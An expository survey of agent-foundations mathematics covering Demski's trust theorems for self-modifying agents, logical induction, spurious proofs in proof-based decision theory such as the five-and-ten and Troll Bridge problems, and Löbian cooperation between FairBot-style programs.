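Demski has done most of the recent work on tiling. In *Seeking Collaborators* (autumn 2024), Demski reported knowing of nobody else from the earlier efforts who was still working on the problem. Demski had by then lost interest in the Löbian approach, because results about probabilistic agents looked strong enough and needed "much less suspicious-looking solutions", and because proving safety properties of the whole system, including that those properties tile, seemed better than proving that every single action is safe.

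The results appear in *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025), which defines one agent as trusting another if, given the chance, it would not prefer to modify the other. This definition covers an AI system that could rewrite itself, people deciding whether to rely on an AI system, and an AI system that lets people correct it or shut it down.

Many standard agents fail the test. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks you for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor pays you $100 if it predicts that you would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $45 on average. Once the coin lands heads, an agent that considers only the outcomes still possible refuses to pay, so before the toss it would like to rewrite itself into an agent that pays. Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, removes this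 conflict by having the agent choose what it would have wanted to commit to before it learned anything.

In one version, the agent starts by choosing a single policy covering every situation. Demski and colleagues prove that such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, as long as its success depends only on its outward behaviour. For any policy that includes self-modification, another policy produces the same outward behaviour without self-modification and does equally well. The theorem is correct but has little to do with trust, because the agent makes every decision in advance in one calculation, leaving its later selves nothing to decide.

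In a more realistic version, the agent chooses one action at a time, and its choices can conflict. Suppose the agent has to press a red or a green button twice, and loses its memory in between. It gets $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing for a mixture. If it thinks there is an 80% chance that its other self presses red, then red is worth $4 on average and green only $2, so it presses red, even though it would modify its other self to press green if it could. The theorem for this version has to assume that such conflicts do not occur.

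The most informative theorem compares forcing a later action now with leaving the choice to one's later self. In outline, the proof goes as follows:

1. Forcing a later action is worth as much as behaving the same way now and having the later self take that action anyway.
2. That is worth at most as much as the best later action.
3. The agent expects whatever its decision rule picks later to be at least as good as the best later action.
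4. The agent knows that it will follow this rule, so leaving the choice open is worth at least as much as forcing it.

The agent never has to know which action it will take, which satisfies the Vingean principle. The argument depends mostly on step 3. Demski and colleagues compare this step to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is, and admit that it nearly violates the principle. Wyeth's swimmer lacks this confidence in its future actions. It stays on the island because it fears it would let itself sink, and it would willingly modify itself to make sure that it swims.

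The other assumptions are also strong. A modification must change the response to only one situation and must not trigger further modifications, and the agent's probabilities must cover its own reasoning. Demski and colleagues call the results sketches and think a realistic theorem needs an account of agents that have not had time to work out the consequences of what they know. *Understanding Trust Project Update* reports that Demski ran the project with four mentees in spring 2025. According to *Abram Demski*, a page from the research training programme MATS, the current question is when one learner with limited rationality should come to trust another.

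### Leaving one level fixed

A commenter on Demski's call asked whether full self-improvement was the right target. If some top level of the learning algorithm approves changes to everything below it but stays fixed itself, the agent never has to approve a replacement for that level. Demski answered that without a detailed understanding of the algorithm, nobody can rule out that it contains agents with their own views about self-improvement.

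The fixed level works where people do understand the system. *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) describes a programming language whose programs can change how the language itself works, provided that each change comes with a proof. A small trusted checker must verify that the change preserves existing results. In one example, a change gives a meaning to the expression `(2 3 4)`, which has a number where a function should be. The expression now multiplies its numbers and gives 24, while `(+ 1 2)` still gives 3. The checker accepts this change but rejects one that would double every numerical result. Users don't have to trust whoever proposes a change, whether it is a person or a language model.

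Programs can also change the standard that the checker applies, but only with approval from one level up, much as in the descending chain. This restriction is reasonable in an engineered system, because the program that checks the proofs doesn't have to approve its own replacement. A system designed to improve its own checker would run into Löb's theorem again.

### What tiling has to do with bacteria

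Wentworth thought in 2021 that tiling ought to be a baseline model of evolution, and that proof systems were an odd setting in which to study it. The biology bears this out. *E. coli* divides into two cells of nearly the same design, which divide in turn. Manfred Eigen worked out in 1971 roughly when a design persists under imperfect copying. If a type leaves σ times as many offspring as its competitors, and a fraction Q of those offspring are faithful copies, the type survives when

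Qσ > 1.

*E. coli* makes about one mutation per thousand divisions, so Q is about 0.999 and an advantage of little more than 0.1% is enough. We can also observe which properties tile in bacteria. In Richard Lenski's long-running evolution experiment, six of twelve *E. coli* populations evolved much higher mutation rates, so accurate copying did not tile in those six.

Cells don't face the Löbian obstacle, because they don't have to approve their offspring in advance. Faulty offspring leave fewer descendants. The obstacle appears when an agent must judge a successor before building it and demands proof. Wentworth is right that tiling is a feature of agents in general and that requiring proof adds a difficulty most of them never face. However, the evolutionary model is of limited help to a designer with only one attempt, because selection works by discarding failures.

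Garrabrant defended proof systems as models that ignore what an agent is made of and are easy to reason about. Fallenstein and Soares had given much the same reason in 2015, years before the exchange, although they were writing about self-improving AI, not agents in general. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, a critique from 2014, argues that a proof about the real world depends on assumed probabilities and so is no more reliable than a statistical calculation. This is right about proofs as a way to build safe machines, but it does not count against proof systems as simplified models.

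A good test of such a model is whether its lessons hold in other settings, and only some of them did. The countdown through weaker systems has no counterpart in Demski's theorems, but the gap between "my successor will have checked this" and "this is good" reappears as the assumption that one's later choices will be as good as the best available. The obstacle also arises outside arithmetic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that the usual logics of knowledge and belief, on which much of game theory and computer science relies, become inconsistent once they allow self-referential sentences, and it offers two logics that avoid this. Garrabrant is therefore right about method, because researchers learned something about trust from studying theorem provers that also applies without them.

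Wentworth also said he would distrust a solution to the tiling problem that came without a general theory, and that view has held up well. Using the unspecified number κ gets around the obstacle from Löb's theorem, but it doesn't explain why one agent should trust another. Demski gave up that line of work partly because its solutions looked suspicious. The newer theorems don't explain how a limited reasoner can judge the quality of thinking it has not done itself. Deep Blue's programmers had to make such a judgement about a program quite unlike themselves, and shareholders make one when they hire a manager. Self-reference makes the problem harder when an agent judges its equal, but much of the difficulty would remain without it.

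## Logical induction: forecasting one's own beliefs

Demski's trust theorems assume that an agent has sensible probabilities for the results of reasoning it has not yet done. Ordinary probability theory does not supply them. Someone who hasn't calculated the 87,653rd digit of π would give it about a 10% chance of being a 7. But if the digit is a 7, this follows from the axioms of arithmetic, just as 1 + 1 = 2 does, and the theory requires equal certainty about both. A reasoner who obeyed the theory would have to know every digit of π before calculating it.

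Logical induction, the MIRI method that Wentworth singled out in the 2021 exchange, weakens this demand. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) requires only that nobody with limited computing power can make unlimited money from the reasoner's mistakes. The method also assigns probabilities to claims about the reasoner's own beliefs, so it shows how much trouble self-reference causes when an agent does not require proof.

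### A market in mathematical sentences

Logical induction treats each sentence of arithmetic as a share that pays $1 if true and nothing if false. On each day n, the reasoner posts a price for every sentence and has to buy or sell at that price. A price of 75 cents means a probability of 75%. Meanwhile, a slow theorem prover publishes its results, and by day n it might have published every theorem of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters.

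The traders are computer programs that see the history of prices and place orders. A trader's running time on day n may grow no faster than a polynomial in n, such as n² or n³. A trader's holdings have a value under each way of marking the sentences "true" or "false" that the published theorems do not yet rule out. A trader exploits the market if these values never fall below some fixed floor but have no ceiling. A market that no polynomial-time trader exploits is a logical inductor. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), a shorter version of the paper, describes an exploiting strategy as one "with finite risk tolerance that earns unbounded profits".

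Suppose the market prices 1 + 1 = 2 at 50 cents every day, and a trader buys one share daily. If the prover publishes the theorem on day 10, the trader has risked at most $5, and from then on it gains 50 cents a day forever. A trader can also profit without knowing which sentences are true. If the prover has published "A or B" but never proves or disproves either one, ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents cost $5 and are worth at least $10.

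A logical inductor's prices must come to reflect any efficiently recognisable pattern, because some trader could profit from a pattern they missed. For example, a slow program might always output 0, 1 or 2, although no single proof covers every input. For large n, the price of "the output on input n is 0, 1 or 2" is close to $1 by day n, even if running the program on that input would take far longer. If no efficient method predicts the digits of π, the price of "the nth digit is a 7" settles near 10 cents.

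Garrabrant and colleagues collected 17 properties that people had wanted from such a reasoner. They designed their algorithm to have two of them, computability and resistance to exploitation, and proved that ten more followed. Those ten include having accurate beliefs about one's own beliefs and trusting one's later beliefs.

### Setting the prices

The algorithm repeats four steps every day:

1. It adds one more polynomial-time trader to its list. A trader that exceeds its time limit places no order.
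2. It enters each trader many times, with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on, and shrinks any order that could lose more than the budget.
3. It combines all the orders into one, giving trader k with budget b the weight 2^(−k−b). If any trader on the list could exploit the market, this combined trader could too.
4. It finds prices at which the combined order for day n gains at most 2^(−n) dollars, whichever sentences turn out to be true.

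The combined trader's total gains therefore stay below ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …, which is $1. It cannot exploit the market, so none of the other traders can either.

Step 4 is circular, because the prices depend on the orders and the orders depend on the prices. Garrabrant and colleagues break the circle by requiring each trader's orders to change continuously with the prices. Suppose an adjustment raises the price of whatever the combined trader buys and lowers the price of whatever it sells, keeping every price between $0 and $1. A theorem by L. E. J. Brouwer guarantees that this adjustment leaves some list of prices, called a fixed point, unchanged. At those prices the trader buys only shares that already cost $1 and sells only shares that already cost nothing, so it cannot gain. The algorithm tries one list of fractions after another until it finds one close enough to a fixed point.

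Garrabrant and colleagues call the algorithm's running time "abysmal" but give no figure, because it depends on the order in which the algorithm tries traders and prices. If the traders deal in 100 sentences and prices are in whole cents, there are about 10²⁰⁰ possible lists of prices. Each day's search still ends with prices that the reasoner can use, whereas the search for a reflective oracle yields guesses that may change later.

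### A sentence about its own price

Let χ be the sentence "the price of χ on day n is below 50 cents". If the price is 40 cents, χ is true, and whoever buys a share gains 60 cents. If the price is 60 cents, χ is false, and whoever sells a share keeps the 60 cents. A trader that always bought below 50 cents and sold otherwise would make a stable price impossible.

The continuity requirement excludes this trader. A permitted trader might buy one share at 49 cents and sell one at 51 cents, with its orders shrinking to zero as the price approaches 50 cents. If it is the only trader, 50 cents is a stable price because the trader does nothing at that price.

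At exactly 50 cents χ is false, so a cleverer trader would sell at that price. But if it sells at 50 cents and buys at 49.9, its order must be zero at some price in between, say 49.95. The algorithm can then set the price there, where χ is true and the trader sells nothing. Later traders can switch from buying to selling over narrower ranges, which forces the price closer to 50 cents without giving them a reliable profit.

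Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of the day-n version of χ tends to 50 cents as n grows, or to 80 cents if the threshold is 80 cents. In the 80-cent case, the share of these sentences that are true keeps returning to about 80%, so the prices are not misleading as probabilities. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to a brain scanner that will measure your confidence in the claim "at 10 a.m. tomorrow you will give this claim less than 80%". As the hour approaches, growing sure that the claim is true, or that it is false, gives you a reason to think the opposite.

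The reflective oracle's coin toss and the 2013 system of self-referential probabilities avoid contradiction in a similar way, but the 2013 proof did not include an algorithm.

### Knowing and trusting one's own prices

The theorem on self-knowledge, which Garrabrant and colleagues call introspection, applies to any efficiently generated list of sentences φ₁, φ₂ and so on, given a lower bound a, an upper bound b, and a margin δ that shrinks towards zero as the days pass. If the price of φₙ on day n is inside the bounds by more than δ, then the price of "φₙ's price today is between a and b" is almost $1. If the price of φₙ is outside the bounds by more than δ, the price of that statement is almost zero. The error in both cases shrinks to zero as n grows.

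Suppose the margin is one cent and the question is whether φₙ costs more than 70 cents. If φₙ costs 72 cents, the market assigns "yes" a probability near 1, and if it costs 68 cents, a probability near 0. At 70.5 cents, the theorem guarantees nothing about that probability. Paradoxical sentences like χ cause no contradiction because their prices end up inside the margin.

Other theorems concern later prices. Today's price is close to the market's present estimate of what the price will be on any later day, so a logical inductor cannot systematically expect to change its mind in a particular direction. The theorem on self-trust goes further:

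E(φ · r) ≳ p · E(r)

E is today's estimate, φ counts as 1 if the sentence is true and 0 if it is false, and ≳ means "at least, up to an error that vanishes". The factor r is 0 if the later price of φ is at most p, 1 if that price is clearly above p, and between 0 and 1 if it is only just above p. Roughly, the market's current probability for φ, conditional on its later probability for φ being above p, is at least about p.

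In the chemical plant, the parent may give only a 30% chance that opening a valve is safe. If it learns that tomorrow's longer calculation will put the chance above 95%, it should raise its own estimate to at least about 95% now. This is a form of Vingean trust, because the parent doesn't need to see the calculation.

The factor r has to be gradual because a version of the theorem with a sharp threshold would be wrong. Suppose φ is "the market's later price for φ will be below 50 cents". Conditional on that price being at least 50 cents, the market should treat φ as false. With a gradual threshold, the market can trust its later prices in general and still expect to do better than them on a paradoxical sentence like φ.

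### Why Löb's theorem does not apply

A prover can establish "if I prove P, then P" only if it already proves P, but a logical inductor can accept "if my later probability for P is above 95%, then P is at least about 95% likely" while still assigning P a low probability.

Repeating Löb's construction with prices shows what happens to the obstacle. Löb used the sentence "if this sentence is provable, then P". Its counterpart is "if this sentence's later price is above 95 cents, then P". When P is a contradiction, the counterpart amounts to "this sentence's later price is at most 95 cents", which is almost the same as χ with a different threshold. Its price settles near 95 cents, where the self-trust theorem gives little weight to small differences. Löb's proof has no such margin, because a sentence is either provable or not and the prover can verify any proof it has found.

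Gödel's limit on consistency proofs still holds. By day n, a logical inductor built on Peano arithmetic assigns a probability near 1 to the claim that no proof of a contradiction has fewer than f(n) symbols, for any computable function f, however fast it grows. But the probability it assigns to "Peano arithmetic is consistent", which sets no limit on proof length, converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1. Its confidence in the axioms, like people's, is based on the fact that no contradiction has been found so far.

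A designer of successors needs broader trust than this. The theorem covers only the same market on a later day, with access to the same theorem prover, so it does not apply to a successor with another design or one whose hardware corrupts its calculations.

### No guarantee by any given day

All these results describe what happens eventually. Setting every price in a logical inductor to zero on day 23 still leaves a logical inductor. The same is true of changing the prices on any finite number of days, so no finite record of prices can violate the criterion.

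A faster algorithm could not remove the problem entirely. Suppose a computable function f gave, for every theorem φ and margin ε, a day after which φ's price stays within ε of $1. A program could then determine whether any sentence φ is a theorem by running two searches at once, one for a proof of φ and the other for a margin ε and a day after f(φ, ε) on which the price is outside that margin. If φ is a theorem, the first search succeeds. If it isn't, its price tends to something below $1, so the second search succeeds. No program can determine this for every sentence, so f does not exist.

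The research agenda *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) points out that the theory puts no upper limit on what a reasoner with limited resources can do and gives no usable estimate of how much computing a given task requires. The theory therefore doesn't help an engineer decide whether to trust a system after an hour of calculation.

### From beliefs to choices

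Logical induction is also not a theory of choice. It does not direct effort towards the sentences that matter for a decision, and it does not specify how to evaluate an action that the agent won't take. If the agent takes whichever action has the highest expected reward at the market's prices, bets about what the other actions would have led to are never settled, so nothing corrects their prices. An agent that wrongly expects disaster from an action may then avoid it for ever, as Wyeth's swimmer does. The Reflective Universal Inductor combines forecasts with choices, but it needs an oracle.

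Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, illustrate the problem with an offer of two options. Option A pays ½ for certain. Option B pays 1 if the agent's program chooses A here and 0 if it chooses B. An agent that knows all logical facts knows which option its program will choose. If the program will choose A, then B is worth 1 and the agent should choose B, but if it will choose B, then B is worth nothing and the agent should choose A. So no agent can both know all logical facts and always choose the better option.

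Their solution is a criterion for agents that face a long series of decisions. The agent considers a set of hypotheses, which are programs that recommend an option and promise a reward for taking it. The agent also announces its own estimate of the reward it will get. It has to meet two conditions:

- Its estimates must not exceed its actual rewards on average, in the long run.
- If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate infinitely often, the agent must have tested that hypothesis by following its recommendations, and the hypothesis must have failed. Failure means that the sum of (reward − promise) over the tests falls without limit.

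In the simple offer, one hypothesis always recommends A and promises ½. This promise is always kept, so the agent can reject the hypothesis only finitely often, and the agent's estimate must be at least ½ from some point on. The first condition then requires the agent to earn at least ½ on average. B pays 0 whenever the agent takes it, so the agent ends up almost always choosing A. The agent never has to work out what B would have paid, so no contradiction arises.

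The same conditions also cover ordinary ignorance. Suppose the agent repeatedly chooses between a guaranteed 0.6 and the value of a distant binary digit of π. If it cannot predict those digits, it learns to take the 0.6.

To build such an agent, Oesterheld and colleagues hold an auction before every decision. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to the limit of its wealth, and the highest bidder determines the agent's choice. The winner pays its bid and receives the actual reward, so hypotheses that promise too much run out of money. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance, such as 1/(n·i²) for hypothesis i in round n. The total allowance per round tends to zero, but each hypothesis receives an unlimited amount over time and so gets further chances.

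The auction takes much less computation than searching for a fixed point. If the hypotheses take time proportional to g(t) in round t, the agent needs only g(t) multiplied by a factor that can grow arbitrarily slowly. The factor is necessary because, if the agent ran as fast as its hypotheses, one of them could calculate the agent's choice, recommend a different option and promise slightly more than the agent's estimate. The agent would never test that hypothesis, and so would violate the second condition. The agent must therefore lie outside its own set of hypotheses, as AIXI does, but here that requires only a little extra computing time.

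Other learning theories judge an agent by regret, the difference between what it earned and what it could have earned. In the simple offer, an agent that doesn't randomise always has regret. When it takes A, B would have earned it 1. Randomising can remove the regret if the environment cannot predict the agent's coin tosses. Oesterheld and colleagues conjecture that logical inductors that randomise could be used to build agents that meet their criterion. But they reject randomisation as a requirement of rationality, partly because minimising regret can mean earning less.

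The criterion constrains play less when two such agents meet. In the prisoner's dilemma used earlier, a player can always secure 1 point by defecting. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that some pairs of agents settle into nearly permanent cooperation, even though each agent considers only the current round. For any other pattern of play that gives both players more than 1 point on average, some pair settles close to it. As with reflective oracles, the theory allows many outcomes and doesn't predict which one two independently designed agents would reach.

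This work counts against the view that an agent needs a self-model to deal with a world that contains predictions of it. The agent in the simple offer faces such a world and copes by trying options and keeping track of promises. But it needs many similar decisions to do this, so a system that must decide only once whether to hand over control to a successor cannot learn from its failures in this way.

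### Wentworth's verdict

Wentworth judged in 2021 that the criterion probably applies to a bacterium but adds little there to older theorems, and that it matters mainly for reflection. Those theorems concern the Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Someone who prices "rain" and "no rain" at 60 cents each will pay $1.20 for a pair of shares that is certain to return $1. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti used such arguments to show that degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability. Logical induction relaxes their condition by counting only losses that an efficient trader could inflict.

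The criterion can be extended to *E. coli*, since Garrabrant and colleagues note that the market could just as well trade in observations, such as the pixels of a webcam. The sentences could be "the aspartate concentration rose during second n", with prices read from CheA activity. But a single cell divides after a finite time, and any behaviour over a finite time satisfies the criterion. Over an endless line of descendants, the criterion would be far too strict. A polynomial-time trader could learn, for example, that the host eats at regular hours, but no cell has anywhere to store that pattern.

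Garrabrant and colleagues point out that the framework also works with weaker traders, so one could allow only traders about as simple as the cell. The criterion would then require little more than that the cell's response not be systematically wrong given what its methyl groups record. The older theorems and ordinary statistics already cover that, so Wentworth was right about the bacterium, though perhaps wrong to think that the criterion applies to it at all.

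The claim about reflection is less convincing. Garrabrant and colleagues sort their theorems into twelve groups, and only the last two concern the reasoner's beliefs about itself. The criterion mainly extends the older theorems by allowing for limited computing, which matters to many agents that never reflect. For example, a chess program that has not searched a position to the end is uncertain about a logical fact about chess, not about itself. Garrabrant and colleagues also expected logical inductors to replace the all-knowing reasoners in economics and game theory. The theory is of little use for *E. coli*, but *E. coli* hardly calculates at all, so it is a poor test of a theory about unfinished calculations.

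The theorems partly support Wentworth's broader hope that reflection will be easier to analyse once other foundations are in place, because self-knowledge and self-trust follow from a condition about losing money that does not mention the reasoner's beliefs about itself. But Garrabrant and colleagues had to restrict traders to continuous orders, because traders respond to prices that their own orders help set. This circularity arises even when every sentence in the market is about prime numbers. The auction avoids it by letting one hypothesis at a time determine the decision, but does not guarantee the consistent probabilities that the market produces.

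## Agents that prove theorems about their own choices

Before logical induction, MIRI's researchers often worked with proof-based decision theory, which Wentworth thought a strange place to start. Its agents know their own code and take the action with the best proven result. Löb's theorem can make such an agent turn down free money. It also lets two programs cooperate where standard game theory predicts they will betray each other.

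### Five dollars or ten

Suppose an agent can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill and wants as much money as possible. Demski and Garrabrant write the agent and its world as two short programs, which can refer to each other's code thanks to Kleene's recursion theorem:

```
def agent():
    search for a long time for proofs of sentences of the form
      "if agent() = 5 then universe() = x, and
       if agent() = 10 then universe() = y"
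    if the search finds one with x > y:
        return 5
    return 10

def universe():
    return agent()
```

If the search is long enough, this agent takes the $5, although one would expect it to take the $10. Let P be the sentence "if the agent takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets $0".

1. Suppose the search finds a proof of P. Since 5 is more than 0, the agent takes $5 and gets $5, so the first half of P is true.
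2. The agent then does not take $10. In logic, "if X then Y" is true whenever X is false, so the second half of P is true as well.
3. The agent can work through steps 1 and 2 by reading the two programs. It can therefore prove that if P is provable, P is true.
4. By Löb's theorem, P is provable. The search finds the proof, and the agent takes $5.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. More thinking doesn't help, because the proof contains no mistake. P is true, but only because the agent acts on it. An agent that uses probabilities has a related problem if it is certain that it won't take the $10, because calculating its expected payoff from taking the $10 means dividing by zero.

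The example is slightly rigged, as Demski and Garrabrant admit, because only a proof in favour of $5 changes what the agent does. An agent that acted on the first proof it found, starting with the shortest, would take the $10 here. But Vladimir Slepnev's *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* had already shown how a spurious proof can mislead such an agent without any rigging. Suppose the universe runs a long calculation before it pays out the $10. A legitimate proof has to follow that calculation, but a spurious proof can skip it and may therefore be shorter. If the calculation leads to a payment of nothing instead of $10, the agent may make the right choice for a bad reason.

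In Slepnev's main example, the agent gets a proof from another program instead of searching for one, and acts on the proof if it is valid. The other program can steer the agent to the worse action using only valid proofs, so checking an adviser's logic is not enough to make the advice safe.

### Hiding the choice from the agent

The best-known repair is the chicken rule, which makes the agent immediately take any action it proves it will not take. Suppose an agent with this rule had a spurious proof that taking $10 yields nothing. It can also prove from the universe's code that taking $10 yields $10. Together, these prove that it will not take $10. The rule then makes it take $10, so the agent has proved something false. If the agent's formal system proves only truths, there can be no such spurious proof. The drawback is that the agent can never prove what it is going to do.

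*A simple approach to 5-and-10* gets the same result in another way. The agent collects every table of payoffs that it can prove correct for whatever action it actually takes, then picks the action with the highest payoff in any table. It doesn't act on the spurious table (5 for the $5 bill, 0 for the $10 bill) because the true table lists 10 for the $10 bill. The agent would take the $5 bill only if it had proved a table listing at least 10 for that bill, and taking the bill would make that table false. However, the agent has to search through proofs of every length, which no ordinary program can finish. When the post appeared, nobody knew whether the problem returns if the search stops at some maximum length.

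An agent that is slightly uncertain about itself can still reason badly about its choices. If it is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem, it can still find the spurious proof within that 95%. Demski and Garrabrant also describe an agent that nearly always turns left. It reasons that it would turn right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits, and that much else would then go wrong too. If it always turns left for that reason, its uncertainty has led it to another bad argument.

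Learning agents can instead try every action at random from time to time. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* treats this as the counterpart of the chicken rule for an agent that chooses using a logical inductor's prices. The trials settle bets about actions the agent would otherwise never take.

The agent learns from random trials what happens when it acts unpredictably, which can differ from what happens when it acts from habit. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, an agent applies for a job as a security guard. The interviewer can read the applicant's character, or even its source code, and wants someone who wouldn't steal. A single random theft may go unpunished because nobody could foresee it, but the interviewer would reject an applicant with a policy of stealing.

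### Troll Bridge

*Troll Bridge*, a thought experiment built on results by Sam Eisenstat, is a problem for all these repairs. An agent gets 10 for crossing a bridge safely and 0 for wading through the stream instead. If it crosses "for a dumb reason", a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10.

The first version uses an agent that takes the action with the highest provable payoff. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses and Peano arithmetic, the agent's logic, is inconsistent. The agent can reason as follows:

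1. Suppose I can prove that crossing leads to −10, and I cross anyway.
2. My code lets me cross only if I have also proved that crossing leads to a better payoff. I have then proved two different payoffs for something I actually do, so arithmetic is inconsistent.
3. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and I get −10.
4. So if I can prove that crossing leads to −10, then crossing does lead to −10. By Löb's theorem, I can prove that crossing leads to −10.

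The agent wades through the stream. This choice is defensible for an agent that demands proof, because it cannot prove that its own logic is consistent. But its certainty that the bridge would have blown up is strange.

In the second version, the agent weighs risks. It gives probability zero to anything it can refute and follows a chicken rule, which makes it cross if its probability of crossing is zero. Otherwise it takes the action with the higher expected payoff. The troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule. The same argument applies, and the agent becomes certain that crossing would end in disaster. It would refuse to cross even if an explosion lost it only a millionth of a point and a safe crossing still earned 10, so the repair leads to a clear mistake here.

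Random exploration does not help either, because the troll can count randomness as a dumb reason to cross. An agent that uses logical induction and explores may cross safely for a long time, earning 10 each time, until it finds the Löbian proof and stops. An ordinary reinforcement learner, which learns from rewards and proves nothing, does not have this problem. If it starts out optimistic enough, it correctly crosses every time.

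Commenters on the post disagreed about whether the agent reasons badly. One summarised its argument as: I would cross only if I had proved my own consistency, which only an inconsistent reasoner can do, so I had better not cross. The post's author replied with a chess analogy. A player sees a queen sacrifice that forces mate in four moves but rejects it, reasoning that only poor players give up their queen and that a poor player would bungle the mate. This reasoning is circular if the sacrifice looks poor only because the player expects to bungle the mate. The charge of circularity is weak against the agent that demands proof but strong against the agent that weighs risks, which had no independent reason to think that crossing was dumb.

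The author did not expect the troll case to matter much in practice, and meant it as a test for theories of "what if" questions. Agents built on this theory need the chicken rule to avoid falling for spurious proofs in simple choices, but even with the rule they fall for another Löbian proof at the bridge.

### Programs that prove each other's cooperation

Löb's theorem applies to any claim that a proof would make true. In the five-and-ten problem the claim was harmful, but it can also be "we will both cooperate".

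Suppose two programs play the prisoner's dilemma once, and each can read the other's source code before it moves. In the version Andrew Critch uses, mutual cooperation gives each player 2 points and mutual defection gives each 1, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. Moshe Tennenholtz called a pair of programs a program equilibrium if neither player could gain by submitting a different program. One such pair is two copies of a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself. The two copies cooperate, but adding a single comment to one of them makes both defect.

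Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied a more flexible program, FairBot:

```
def fairbot(opponent):
    if there is a proof that opponent(fairbot) = "cooperate":
        return "cooperate"
    return "defect"
```

FairBot cooperates only when it has proved that its opponent will too, so nobody can exploit it if its logic is sound. Slepnev proved that two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each must first prove that the other will cooperate. Let A be the statement "the first cooperates with the second" and B the statement "the second cooperates with the first".

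1. If B is provable, the first program finds the proof and cooperates, so A is true. In the same way, if A is provable, B is true.
2. So if "A and B" is provable, then A and B are both true. Anyone who reads the two programs can prove this.
3. By Löb's theorem, "A and B" is provable. Both searches find a proof, and both programs cooperate.

The argument doesn't require the two programs to be identical. They can be written in different programming languages and even use different formal systems, provided that the systems have enough in common. FairBot acts on proofs of cooperation and not on proofs of defection, so two FairBots don't defect against each other, though that outcome might seem just as consistent. CupodBot does the reverse and cooperates unless it can prove that the opponent will defect. By the same reasoning, two CupodBots defect against each other, even though CupodBot looks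 kinder than FairBot.

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, and Barasz and colleagues consider this a waste of points. Their PrudentBot adds a check that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects. It cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself, and it defects against CooperateBot. The added check needs a logic stronger than Peano arithmetic. FairBot defects against a constant defector because it finds no proof that the defector will cooperate, and Peano arithmetic cannot prove that this search will fail without assuming its own consistency. PrudentBot has to check how the opponent treats a third program because, as Barasz and colleagues prove, a program of this general type that checks only how the opponent treats it cannot cooperate with FairBot unless it also cooperates with CooperateBot.

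### A limit on the length of proofs

These programs search for proofs of any length, so no computer could run them. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) limited the search to proofs of at most k characters. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what two such FairBots would do. All of them got it wrong at first, either expecting both searches to fail or giving an invalid argument for cooperation.

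Critch's theorem concerns a statement p(k) about a number k. Write □ₙ for "there is a proof of at most n characters". Suppose the system proves that, for every k,

□_f(k) p(k) → p(k),

where f is a computable function that grows fast enough. There is then a threshold k̂ such that the system proves p(k) for every k above k̂. With an efficient way of coding proofs, f only has to grow faster than the number of digits in k. The reason is that one general argument covers every k, and applying it to a particular k mostly takes the space needed to write that number down. If k is 10¹⁰⁰, that is 333 binary digits, so the proof fits easily into the space allowed. For FairBots, p(k) is "two FairBots with limit k cooperate".

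The theorem also answers an objection to the five-and-ten argument. *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* says the argument wrongly equates "P is provable" with "this particular search finds a proof of P". A search can indeed miss an existing proof if it is short or skips some proofs. But if the agent checks every proof up to a large enough length, the bounded theorem guarantees that it finds the spurious one.

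How large the limit has to be is still unknown. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, lists finding an explicit threshold for one concrete system as an open problem. A solution would give an estimate of the resources cooperation requires, in addition to showing that cooperation is possible.

Critch also argued that FairBots cause trouble for causal decision theory, which judges an action by what it causes. Two FairBots that run in separate rooms and print their moves at the same moment cannot affect each other's moves, so on a causal view each would do better to defect. But it is logically impossible for one FairBot to defect while the other cooperates, because the cooperator has proved that its opponent cooperates. Asking what would happen if a FairBot defected is like asking what would happen if the agent in the five-and-ten problem took the $10, because in each case the program's code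 rules out the action.

### The results of November 2026

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, November 2026) puts this theory into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Language models wrote most of the 159,000 lines in about two months. The work includes a bounded version of Löb's theorem for a fully specified proof system. Critch had assumed that the system can verify its own proofs efficiently, whereas Duclaux and colleagues proved a weaker bound that is still enough.

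Duclaux and colleagues also settled what a bounded FairBot does against CupodBot. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, had conjectured that FairBot defects and CupodBot cooperates when the limit is large, but the obvious argument from symmetry had a gap. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout FairBot's code turns it into CupodBot, but it doesn't swap the two words inside the proof checker. Duclaux and colleagues built a proof system that treats the two actions alike, so swapping them turns every proof into another of the same length. The two programs' searches must then succeed or fail together, so the programs make opposite moves. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so it must be the one that defects, whatever the limit k.

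The table gives the moves for large limits, with the row program's move first (C for cooperate, D for defect).

| | CooperateBot | Always defects | FairBot | CupodBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | C, C | C, D | C, C | C, C |
| Always defects | D, C | D, D | D, D | D, D |
| FairBot | C, C | D, D | C, C | D, C |
| CupodBot | C, C | D, D | C, D | D, D |

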